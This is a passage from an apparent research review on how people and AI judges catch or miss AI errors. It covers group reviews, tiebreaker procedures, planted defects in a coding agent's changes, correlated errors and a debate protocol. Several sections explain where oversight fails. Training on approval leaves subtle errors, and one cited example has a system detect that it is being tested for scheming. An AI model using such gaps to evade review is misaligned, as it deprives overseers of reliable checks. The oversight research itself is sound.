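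## Experiments with people checking AI advice, alone and together

Experiments on AI-assisted decisions have some features that the brain-link trials lacked. Every participant can see and judge the case, the researchers know which of the AI's answers are wrong, and a few studies compare people who confer with people who work alone. Accepting a wrong answer from the AI counts as a miss, and rejecting a right one counts as a false alarm.

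People working alone often follow wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on judging tutoring, tutors who saw a wrong label from an AI system answered wrongly 66% of the time, and online participants did so 75.5% of the time. A colleague might keep a reviewer from following wrong advice, or might be swayed by it too and reinforce the mistake.

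### Groups that followed the algorithm more

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked 326 people recruited online to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each case, participants saw a short profile of the defendant, including age, criminal record and current charge, and the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial algorithm that several American states have used. Ninety-three people worked alone. The other 233 formed 92 groups of two or three, which discussed each case in a chat room until they agreed. Everyone first practised on eight cases and learned the true outcomes, so they had seen the algorithm make mistakes.

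| | People alone | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 60% | 73% |
| Accepted its wrong predictions | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected its right predictions | 37% | 24% |
| Made the right final prediction | 55.3% | 57.8% |

Groups followed the algorithm more than people working alone did, whether it was right or wrong. The small difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. The algorithm was right in only 56.7% of the cases the researchers prepared, so the groups' gains when it was right nearly cancelled their losses when it was wrong.

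Most AI systems that organisations rely on are presumably right more often than that. Suppose one is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and people accept and reject its answers at the same rates as in the experiment. Groups would be right in about 74% of cases and individuals in about 62%, because groups would reject far fewer right answers. But groups would let through 34 of the 50 errors, compared with about 27 for individuals. A company that measured only overall accuracy would prefer the groups, even though they would catch fewer errors.

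Chiang and colleagues compared groups with single people but not with nominal groups, so they did not test whether conversation works better than a vote. A rough calculation suggests that a vote would have caught more errors. If three people each reject 47% of wrong predictions, as the individuals did, and their errors are unrelated, a majority will reject about 45%, whereas the real groups rejected 32%. Under a one-flag rule, the same three people would stop 85% of the wrong predictions but also 75% of the right ones, because the individuals were not good at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

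Judging from the chat logs, the algorithm seems to have gained influence partly by giving many groups a starting point. Its prediction was on the screen before anyone spoke, and one conversation opened with "I agree with the machine prediction." The algorithm also served as a tiebreaker. In one group, a member thought a man charged with stealing a car would probably reoffend, and another thought he would not. A third suggested that, since they couldn't agree, they should "just go with the machine", and the first member gave way.

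When a group splits over a yes-or-no question, at least one member disagrees with the algorithm. Under a one-flag rule, that one objection would stop the item. If the group instead uses the algorithm's answer to break the tie, it dismisses the objection on the basis of the answer being disputed.

Other groups overruled the algorithm when one member gave a clear reason, for example that a defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile. Group members were also more confident than individuals when they rightly overruled it. Chiang and colleagues conjecture that groups follow the algorithm when everybody's opinion is weak and reject it when somebody disagrees strongly. If so, a hesitant reviewer's correct doubt is especially likely to be dropped in discussion.

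Conferring made accuracy more even between Black and White defendants. Individuals judged 48% of Black defendants and 62% of White defendants correctly, while groups judged 57% and 59% correctly.

The researchers also looked at whether groups benefited from having members who think differently. Before the experiment, each person had judged eight defendants without the algorithm, which showed how far race and the seriousness of the charge affected their predictions. A group counted as cognitively diverse if even its two most similar members were affected in different ways. Diverse groups followed the algorithm 60% of the time, compared with 75% for the rest, but they were no more accurate. They seem to have disagreed with the algorithm more often without being better at spotting its errors. However, only 13 groups were diverse. Pairs could also meet the definition more easily than groups of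 three, so group size may explain part of the difference.

### Groups that relied on the AI less

Natali, Marconi and colleagues found a different pattern in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. Forty-six master's students solved 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated chatbot, whose answers the researchers had written in advance. The advice was right on the first nine puzzles, to build trust, and wrong on six of the last ten. Twenty-two students worked alone with the chatbot, and the other 24 worked in groups of four.

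Everyone first answered each puzzle privately. Some groups then saw the chatbot's answer and had two minutes to discuss it. Other groups talked for a minute and recorded a joint answer before seeing the chatbot's, then had one more minute to reach a final decision. The table gives the share of wrong answers at each stage. For groups, the first column combines the members' private answers, weighted by their confidence.

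| | Before advice or discussion | After discussion, before advice | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that saw the advice first | 42.1% | – | 21.1% |
| Groups that talked first | 50.0% | 42.1% | 25.0% |
| Students working alone | – | – | 30.9% |

The chatbot was wrong on 31.6% of the puzzles, and students who worked alone with it did hardly better. Groups did better than both. They were also less likely than individuals to switch from a right answer to the chatbot's wrong one, especially if they had talked before seeing its advice.

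The experiment had too few groups to show which order is better. The paper describes six groups, although its statistical tests imply seven. Three groups saw the advice first. The final error rates of the two kinds of group differ by about four percentage points, which is less than one puzzle in 19. One unusually good puzzle-solver could have produced a difference of this size. The groups that saw the advice first had started eight points ahead, so the groups that talked first improved more, and they had half as long to consider the advice. Even the groups' lead over the chatbot was not statistically significant.

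Natali and colleagues conclude that discussion with peers improves performance the most, but their figures only modestly support this. In the groups that talked before seeing the chatbot's advice, discussion cut total errors from 38 to 32. The total fell to 19 after they saw the advice, though they also had another minute to talk.

Several differences could explain why groups resisted wrong advice in this experiment but not in the one with COMPAS. The students committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the people judging defendants saw the algorithm's prediction from the start. A student who solves a logic puzzle can also show the others why the answer is right, but people discussing a defendant in a chat room can't prove that the defendant will reoffend. Code review is often closer to the puzzles, because reviewers can test their suspicions.

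The two studies also measured reliance differently. Chiang and colleagues counted every wrong prediction that a group accepted, including those its members would have made anyway. Natali and colleagues counted cases in which people dropped an initially correct answer. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) can separate these outcomes because its quiz teams confer and answer before they see the answers of two AI systems. The researchers can then count how often a team abandons a right answer and how often it keeps a wrong one that an AI system could have corrected.

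### A colleague's verdict beside the AI's

People checking AI advice may see each other's verdicts even if they never talk. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this with 428 people who judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. An AI model gave its answer for each of the 20 reviews and was right on 15. Some participants also saw a second opinion from another person, who had judged the review without seeing the AI's answer.

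The second opinions made people less likely to follow the AI. When the opinions came from peers who usually agreed with the AI, participants accepted about 12 percentage points fewer of its wrong answers, but also rejected about 6 points more of its right ones. People relied on the AI even less when the peers disagreed with it more often. Overall accuracy did not change significantly in either case. On any given review, a peer's disagreement with the AI made people less willing to follow it, whether the AI was right or wrong.

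This tradeoff could still suit a team trying to catch errors. If an AI system is wrong in 50 cases out of 1,000 and the same changes apply, second opinions will lead people to reject about 6 more of its errors and 58 more of its right answers. That is worthwhile if accepting an error is more than about ten times as bad as rejecting a right answer.

Few participants can have read all 20 film reviews properly, though. Each review had at least 280 words, and the typical participant finished the whole experiment in 176 seconds. The results therefore mostly show how people weigh two verdicts on something they have barely examined.

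In a second experiment, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from another AI model, but this made no clear difference. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) varied how many AI systems advised each person. On an income-prediction task, people with three advisers were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6% for people with one. People with five advisers did not do significantly better than people with one.

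In the third experiment by Lu and colleagues, participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for one, and just over a third ever did. The 31 people who asked at least once and whose peers usually agreed with the AI accepted 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 61% for similar people who had no access to second opinions. These 31 people did not reject significantly more right answers. But participants chose when to ask, as the Sydney nurses did with their optional double checks, so those who asked may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers did not measure.

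### A second person to break ties

In these experiments on film reviews, people saw the AI's answer before giving their own. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a procedure in which a person and an AI system each judge a case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer either, breaks the tie.

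The researchers compared the tiebreaker procedure with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final decision. They used ten existing data sets, with more than 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting deepfake videos and predicting rearrest. The tiebreaker procedure was more accurate in every data set, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points across all ten. It was also clearly more accurate than the usual arrangement in 11 of 16 comparisons where the AI explained its answer.

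The procedure gained this advantage when the AI was right and gave some of it back when the AI was wrong.

| | AI right (77% of cases) | AI wrong (23% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy compared with people who saw AI advice | 10.4 points higher | 11.9 points lower |
| Accuracy compared with people who saw no AI advice | 15.9 points higher | 17.2 points lower |
| Advised people who kept their own answer when the AI disagreed | 66% | 80% |
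| Tiebreakers who sided against the AI | 29% | 47% |

People advised by the AI usually kept their first answer when it disagreed, so they missed many chances to correct a mistake but were protected when the AI was wrong. Tiebreakers, who had no first answer to defend, recognised most of the AI's right answers but sided with it slightly more than half the time when it was wrong. Cases that mislead an AI system are often difficult for people too.

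The procedure is in effect a majority vote among two people and the AI, in which the second person votes only if the first disagrees with the AI. That suits diagnosis, where the AI's opinion is useful evidence and every mistake counts equally. But if the purpose is to catch the AI's errors, the AI has one of the three votes on its own work, and its error is accepted unless both people reject it.

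Suppose each of two people, working independently, recognises 60% of the AI's errors and wrongly objects to 20% of its sound answers. The tiebreaker procedure would stop fewer errors than one person alone, 36% (0.6 × 0.6), but would reject only 4% of sound answers. A one-flag rule would stop 84% of errors but reject 36% of sound answers.

In the running example, the coding agent has in effect voted for its own change. If the database engineer agrees, the company accepts the change and the security engineer never sees it. Berger and colleagues suggest saving scarce experts for tiebreaks, which makes sense for raising overall accuracy with little expert time. But it would be a poor way to use the security engineer to catch a deleted permission check, because she would see only changes that someone else had already questioned.

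The gap between 80% and 47% still overstates how good advised people were at catching errors. The 80% covers only people who had given the right answer before they saw the AI's wrong one. They just had to keep their answer, while the tiebreakers had to find the right one themselves. Overall accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong is a fairer comparison. By that measure, people who saw no advice did best, advised people did about five percentage points worse, and the tiebreaker procedure did worst.

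The researchers simulated the tiebreaks in these data sets. They took judgments that people had made alone, paired them in every possible way, and calculated what the procedure would have decided. In practice, a tiebreaker would know that a colleague and an AI system had disagreed, and might look harder or side with whichever had the better reputation. The first reviewer would know that someone else might settle the matter, and could become less careful, as the less experienced nurses did when a second nurse was going to check their work.

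A team could keep the separate judgments but investigate every disagreement instead of letting a vote dismiss it. In the ten data sets, the AI disagreed with a person's first answer and was right in 21% of cases, and disagreed and was wrong in 13%. About three in eight disagreements would therefore have exposed an AI error. The procedure Berger and colleagues tested already needs a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, so much of the work would be the same.

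### Noticing an error and acting on it

To stop an error, a reviewer must notice it and then act on it. Researchers can study these steps separately by planting errors in an AI system's work. The tasks in these experiments are often artificial. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that much of the empirical research on human oversight consists of controlled studies that use such tasks and proxy measures.

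In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied a situation similar to the deleted permission check. In their experiment, 36 programmers each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code broke a requirement but passed the automated checks. Although the instructions had explained that the checks covered only basic functionality, the programmers fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects, or 39%.

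Participants seldom realized they had missed something. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the failures for which they gave a rating. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it. Some never ran a test that could have revealed the problem, and others produced evidence of it but misread it. People readily identified a defect when it made the automated checks fail and a comment pointed to it, so their main difficulty was finding and interpreting the evidence.

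A visible failure may also have made programmers more alert. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects on tasks immediately after such a failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The samples are small, but a reviewer's vigilance may fade after a single piece of good work from the agent.

Dissanayake and colleagues tested people one at a time, so their results do not measure what a team would catch. The average success rate of 39% is also a poor basis for predicting it, because success varied from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the easiest. Suppose three reviewers check each item, and a defect counts as caught if any of them flags it. If each caught 39% of defects independently, together they would catch 77%. But if they had the success rates seen on each task and erred independently within it, they would catch about 98% of defects like the easiest one and 22% of defects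 like the hardest.

Results from other kinds of work are similar, with exceptions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught roughly a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), however, people who used an AI assistant to review default judgments, which courts issue when one side fails to respond, caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

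In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) recorded whether people noticed AI errors separately from whether they acted on them. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could change their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, and 26 of these were clear enough to use as planted errors.

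The experts disagreed with the planted errors 44% of the time and with correct AI scores 10% of the time. They caught 29% of planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those four points off. Yet they changed their own scores only slightly more often after seeing a planted error (21% of the time) than after seeing a correct AI score (17%).

Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad AI score without changing their own ratings. This can be the right response, because an expert who has already given the right score should keep it when the AI gives a wrong one. But if an organisation sees only the final scores, an expert who rejected the AI's error and one who never noticed it may leave identical records. A review form can avoid this by asking separately for the reviewer's own answer and whether the AI's output is wrong.

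The answers to that question could also be used in a one-flag rule. If two such experts disagreed with AI scores independently, at least one would object to 69% of the planted errors and 19% of the correct scores.

More experts would not have helped with every fault in the videos. In one video, the narrator placed DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI system noticed the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video on their own. One expert had commented that they didn't know enough biology to judge it.

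## Errors that people share without communicating

The 12 experts who accepted the mistake about DNA copying had each scored the video alone, so none could have adopted the error from a colleague. Software engineers met the same problem in the 1980s, when they tried to build systems that would keep working despite coding mistakes.

### Twenty-seven programs written separately

In N-version programming, several people write the same program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. The method assumes that separately written versions will fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data to determine whether to launch an interceptor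 at a missile. The students could not discuss the work with one another, and each version had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million new cases and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and six of those never failed. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed together, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

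In the published counts, the average program failed on about 700 cases in a million. Two programs picked at random both failed on about 13 in a million, so a second program gave a great deal of protection. But the pair still failed together about 36 times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent (about 0.4 in a million).

Programs from different universities also failed together, so a shared teacher or classroom doesn't explain the overlap. One program from Virginia failed on 323 cases, and one from California failed on all of them. Many of the shared faults came from misunderstanding the problem. For example, some programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Simple slips, such as looking up the wrong entry in a list, tended to make programs fail separately.

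Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may remove individual slips and leave behind shared misconceptions. If so, automated tests filter an agent's code changes in a similar way before people review them, and the faults that remain may be the kind that several people overlook.

The experiment used short programs for a single problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and its designers replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they had never claimed the method was useless, only that it might be less reliable than the theory predicted. People are now trying N-version programming again because AI has made extra versions cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

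Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in systems whose failures must be extremely rare. Review teams have a milder version of this problem. The five independent reviewers in the earlier calculation all miss the same fault only 0.24% of the time, so an organisation would need to plant about 4,000 faults to expect ten joint misses.

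### Different reviewers, related evidence

Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, built a mathematical model of the correlation between two experts' judgments. Each expert weighs several cues, or pieces of evidence. The correlation between their judgments depends on the number of cues, how strongly the cues correlate with one another, how they differ, what weight each expert gives them, and how consistently the expert applies those weights. The correlation between the cues turned out to be central.

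Two reviewers can rely on different evidence and still miss the same errors. Suppose the database engineer judges a change mainly by its automated tests and the security engineer judges it mainly by the written summary. If each source misleads its reader on 20% of faulty changes, independently of the other, both engineers will miss 4% of them. But the coding agent may have written both the tests and the summary, in which case anything it misunderstood will probably appear in both. If the correlation between the two sources' errors is 0.5, both engineers will miss 12%.

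A company might therefore gain more from giving its reviewers different sources than from stopping them from talking to each other. One engineer could read the code without the summary while another logs in as a user and tries the export page. However, the model covers every kind of agreement, and experts with correlated evidence will also agree more often when they are right.

### Whether AI errors have reached human forecasts

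When reviewers all consult AI systems, those systems become part of their evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared probability estimates from three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the effective-number formula, three such models are worth about 1.2 independent ones.

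Part of that correlation is unavoidable. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who both give 50% to a coin toss will have identical errors however the coin lands. Spiro contrasts the figure with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those come from earlier research and may not be comparable. The models are also old, and the errors of newer ones may be more or less correlated.

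Spiro then looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people. Spiro took 179 questions that were open when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and compared the Metaculus community's forecast before the launch with its first forecast after 1 February 2023. The forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but they had also moved towards the truth. After allowing for that, Spiro found no clear sign of AI influence.

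This is weak evidence that people resisted the models. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and ChatGPT was about two months old when the later period began. Metaculus users also had little reason to defer to the models, since their combined forecasts had an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model.

Spiro infers that the models learned human biases from human writing, because people's errors before ChatGPT already varied by topic in much the same way as the models' errors did. For example, both people and models overestimated the chances of events in technology by about 25 percentage points. The comparison covers only five topics, and the resemblance had disappeared in the later questions, perhaps by chance. But if the inference is right, a reviewer can share an AI system's errors without ever consulting it.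 The tiebreaker procedure, in which a second person looks only if the first disagrees with the AI, would let such errors through.

### How one assistant can reduce shared errors

An experiment in cancer diagnosis found that sharing an AI assistant can make people's errors more independent. In *Tool and tutor?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 336 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital, all beginners at reading lung scans, to say whether each of 30 scans showed cancer. They randomly assigned the trainees to receive help from an AI system during a training workshop, during the task, at both stages or at neither. The system marked the suspicious spot and estimated the probability of cancer, and it judged 25 of the 30 scans correctly.

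The trainees worked alone. The researchers then formed every possible committee of three within each group and took the majority's answer.

| AI help | Individual accuracy | Committee accuracy | Committee accuracy if errors were independent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.678 | 0.705 | 0.756 | 0.051 |
| In training only | 0.710 | 0.733 | 0.797 | 0.064 |
| During the task only | 0.755 | 0.826 | 0.849 | 0.023 |
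| In both | 0.813 | 0.888 | 0.908 | 0.020 |

Without AI help, voting gained only about a third of what it would have gained with independent errors. AI help during the task more than halved this shortfall. He and colleagues also calculated a shared-error score. For each scan that a trainee got wrong, they counted how many of the other 83 people in the same group also got it wrong, and then averaged the counts. Help during the task cut this score from 47.1 to 25.7. Some of the drop reflects fewer mistakes. If the mistakes had been spread evenly over the scans, the scores would have been about 27 without help and 20 with it, so the excess over an even spread fell from about 20 to about 5.

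The likely reason is that the same difficult scans had fooled many of the unaided trainees, and the AI system got enough of those scans right to make shared errors less common. The trainees who had help only during the task also disagreed with the system 67% of the time when it was wrong and 23% of the time when it was right, so many of their remaining mistakes were their own.

Whether an assistant increases or reduces shared errors thus depends on which cases it gets wrong and how readily people accept its wrong answers. Suppose 100 faulty changes include 30 hard ones, which each reviewer misses 80% of the time, and 70 easy ones, which each misses 5% of the time. Two reviewers working separately will both miss about 19 of the 100. Suppose both then use an assistant that judges 25 of the hard changes correctly, which cuts each reviewer's miss rate on those to 20%, but misjudges the other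 five, which raises it to 90%. They will both miss about five of the 100. If the assistant instead misjudges all 30 hard changes, raising the miss rate on each to 90%, they will both miss about 24.

The second assistant resembles the model studied by Shi and colleagues. Committees that saw that model's candidate answers did worse on the questions it got wrong. The second assistant would also be hard to recognise from ordinary records, because it judges 70% of the faults correctly and each reviewer's miss rate rises by only three percentage points.

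The hospital result is less encouraging for a team mainly concerned about misses. Trainees with AI help during the task missed 29% of cancers, while those without help missed 21%. Overall accuracy was still higher with help because those trainees raised fewer false alarms. The gap in the table combines both kinds of mistake, so it doesn't show whether misses overlapped less among trainees with help. Committees with help during the task were no more accurate than the AI system alone (82.6% against 83.3%), but committees with help at both stages were more accurate than the AI.

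He and colleagues conclude that AI help in training makes beginners reason more alike, but the evidence is thin. The gap widened only from 0.051 to 0.064, and the statistical tests regrouped the same people thousands of times on the same scans, so they can't show that other people would differ in the same way. A second experiment, with 240 other trainees, gives better evidence that the benefit of help during the task is real. Trainees who had help with only the first 15 scans were more accurate on the last 15, when they could no longer copy the assistant, than those who never had help, and their committees' gap was half as large.

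### Nine AI judges and about two opinions

Reviewers could each use a different AI system in the hope of avoiding a common cause of error. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how different such systems are by having nine models from seven companies judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted as correct the answer that most of 100 people had chosen for each of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

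The nine models' combined vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the pairs. When the models were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while unanimous independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges.

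Choosing models from different companies hardly reduced the overlap in their errors. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different ones, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

Kohli finds that people are more independent than models, with ten people equivalent to four to six independent judges. This comparison overstates how independent people are, because the majority of people defines the right answer. A mistake that most people make therefore counts as correct instead of as a shared error. But the answer key doesn't explain the overlap among models, because the nine models were still equivalent to only two independent judges on another test with fixed right answers.

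Agreement among AI advisers is also persuasive. In an experiment in *More Isn't Always Better*, people answered first and then saw the answers from a panel of AI advisers. The table covers people who first answered correctly and then saw a panel of three in which the majority was wrong.

| What people predicted | Kept the right answer when one adviser supported it | Kept it when all three opposed it |
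|---|---|---|
| Someone's income | 60% | 21% |
| Whether a defendant would reoffend | 75% | 42% |
| Whether someone would want a second date | 65% | 32% |

Unanimity also helped when the advisers were right. On the income task, people who had started out wrong switched to the right answer 90% of the time when all three advisers gave it, and 46% of the time when only two did. The researchers didn't choose which cases the advisers agreed on, so those cases may have differed in other ways. Still, people seem to find a wrong panel hardest to resist when it is unanimous, and correlated errors make unanimous wrong panels more common.

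Unexpectedly low disagreement can be a sign that advisers share errors. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how often independent advisers should disagree. With 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will take each side on about 61% of questions. A panel that splits much less often than this probably shares errors, unless many of the questions are easy or its members differ greatly in accuracy. The calculation also applies to people, so a manager with rough estimates of her reviewers' accuracy could use it before anyone knows which verdicts were right.

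### When training finds what reviewers miss

Developers often train AI systems on human approval, which can unintentionally worsen the overlap in what reviewers miss. People rate the system's work, and training makes highly rated kinds of output more common. This discourages errors that raters notice, but the errors they miss survive because the flawed work still earns approval. Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the remaining errors will be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

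Suppose a coding agent makes 800 obvious errors and 200 subtle ones. Each reviewer catches 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, and within each kind, the reviewers' misses are unrelated. One reviewer misses 260 errors, and a second would catch 90 of those. Training the agent on reviewers' approval then removes 95% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones.

| | Before training | After training |
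|---|---|---|
| Errors the agent makes | 1,000 | 220 |
| Errors the first reviewer catches | 740 | 54 |
| Errors the first reviewer lets through | 260 | 166 |
| Of those, errors a second reviewer would catch | 90 | 20 |

The agent has improved, and fewer errors get through. But a manager who sees only the caught errors will think errors have fallen by 93%, when undetected errors have fallen by 36%. The second reviewer has also become much less useful, although neither reviewer has changed and the two have never spoken. Bowkis and colleagues think the problem could grow, because continued training may make errors increasingly hard to spot.

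This argument assumes that reviewers have much the same weaknesses as the people whose ratings shaped the system. A reviewer with different training, or one who runs the program instead of reading about it, should be less affected. However, using different human reviewers may not be enough, because AI systems can also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent writes a test of whether another AI system is scheming (covertly pursuing its own aim) and names the file "scheming_test.py", so the system can tell from the name that it is being tested.

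The same overlap can affect a whole body of research. If ten papers suggesting that a new AI system is safe all rely on the same mistaken theory of how such systems behave, that mistake undermines all ten, even though together they look like strong evidence. The people assessing the papers may also hold that theory.

### A debate that allows for human error

Another approach is to accept that people share errors and design a procedure that still works if the shared errors are few enough. Irving and Hilton (2025), writing for the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), propose this for debate, in which one AI system argues that a statement is true and another tries to refute it. The argument breaks down into smaller questions, and people answer some of these.

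The proposal assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. The AI system attacking the statement may therefore replace the human answers to any set of questions within that fraction. The system defending the statement can win only with an argument that survives these changes. In theory, if both systems have unlimited ability, the defending system wins exactly when there is an argument that holds up despite that share of errors.

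Suppose the defender claims that the deleted permission check was unnecessary. If the whole case rests on a reviewer's answer that another file enforces the limits, the attacker can win by overturning that answer. The defender therefore needs several lines of support that don't all depend on the same few answers. The procedure doesn't require the reviewers' errors to be independent, so it might work even when everyone gets the same answer wrong.

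The unsolved problem is which questions to count when measuring how often people are wrong. One option is to count the questions people ordinarily face. Suppose reviewers are wrong on 1% of a million such questions, or 10,000 of them. AI systems trained to win debates might learn to ask mainly about those 10,000. People could then be wrong most of the time in the debates while still meeting the 1% limit on ordinary questions.

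Researchers could instead count the questions that come up in debates between trained systems. They can observe these questions directly, but they would then have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly, however strange the questions are.

A commenter on the post raises a related difficulty, but isn't sure how far it applies. The questions that bear on any one dispute are a tiny share of all possible questions, so the attacker might be able to overturn every human answer relevant to that dispute. The discussion also covers how to measure human error when there are no reliable answers for comparison. One participant suggests giving teams of experts more time and seeing how often their answers differ. Another suggests raising ε until the system stops being useful and then lowering it slightly, but admits this isn't a great option.

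The procedure is also hard to run, because the attacker can't write down every question it would reject. Irving and Hilton suggest saving a copy of the attacking system before the debate and asking the copy whether it would reject each question as it arises. Sampling other questions would show whether the copy rejects too many. The copy would have to work out much of its strategy in advance, which they think could be very difficult.

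### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

People who check an AI system on unfamiliar subjects can be wrong far more than 1% of the time. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated which of two answers was right, saw an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew the model was usually but not always right.

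The model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants were right on about 74% after their research. Their confidence in the model's answer rose after they read it and again after they researched it, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value.

Someone who looks for evidence against an answer and finds none can reasonably become a little more confident in it. But when the answer is wrong, some people should find strong evidence against it, so average confidence would fall if everyone weighed what they found correctly. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in average confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. Several participants said they sided with the model because they found nothing that specifically disputed it.

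The freelancers recorded a first estimate before they saw the model's answer, as careful teams might ask reviewers to do. This didn't protect them, probably because they knew so little about the subject that their estimates were not much better than guesses. A database engineer reviewing database code has more knowledge of her own to check an agent's summary against.

Half of the participants also received a list of research questions the same model had written to help people check its answer. These participants were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Experts examined the lists for the answers the model had got wrong and judged that only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.
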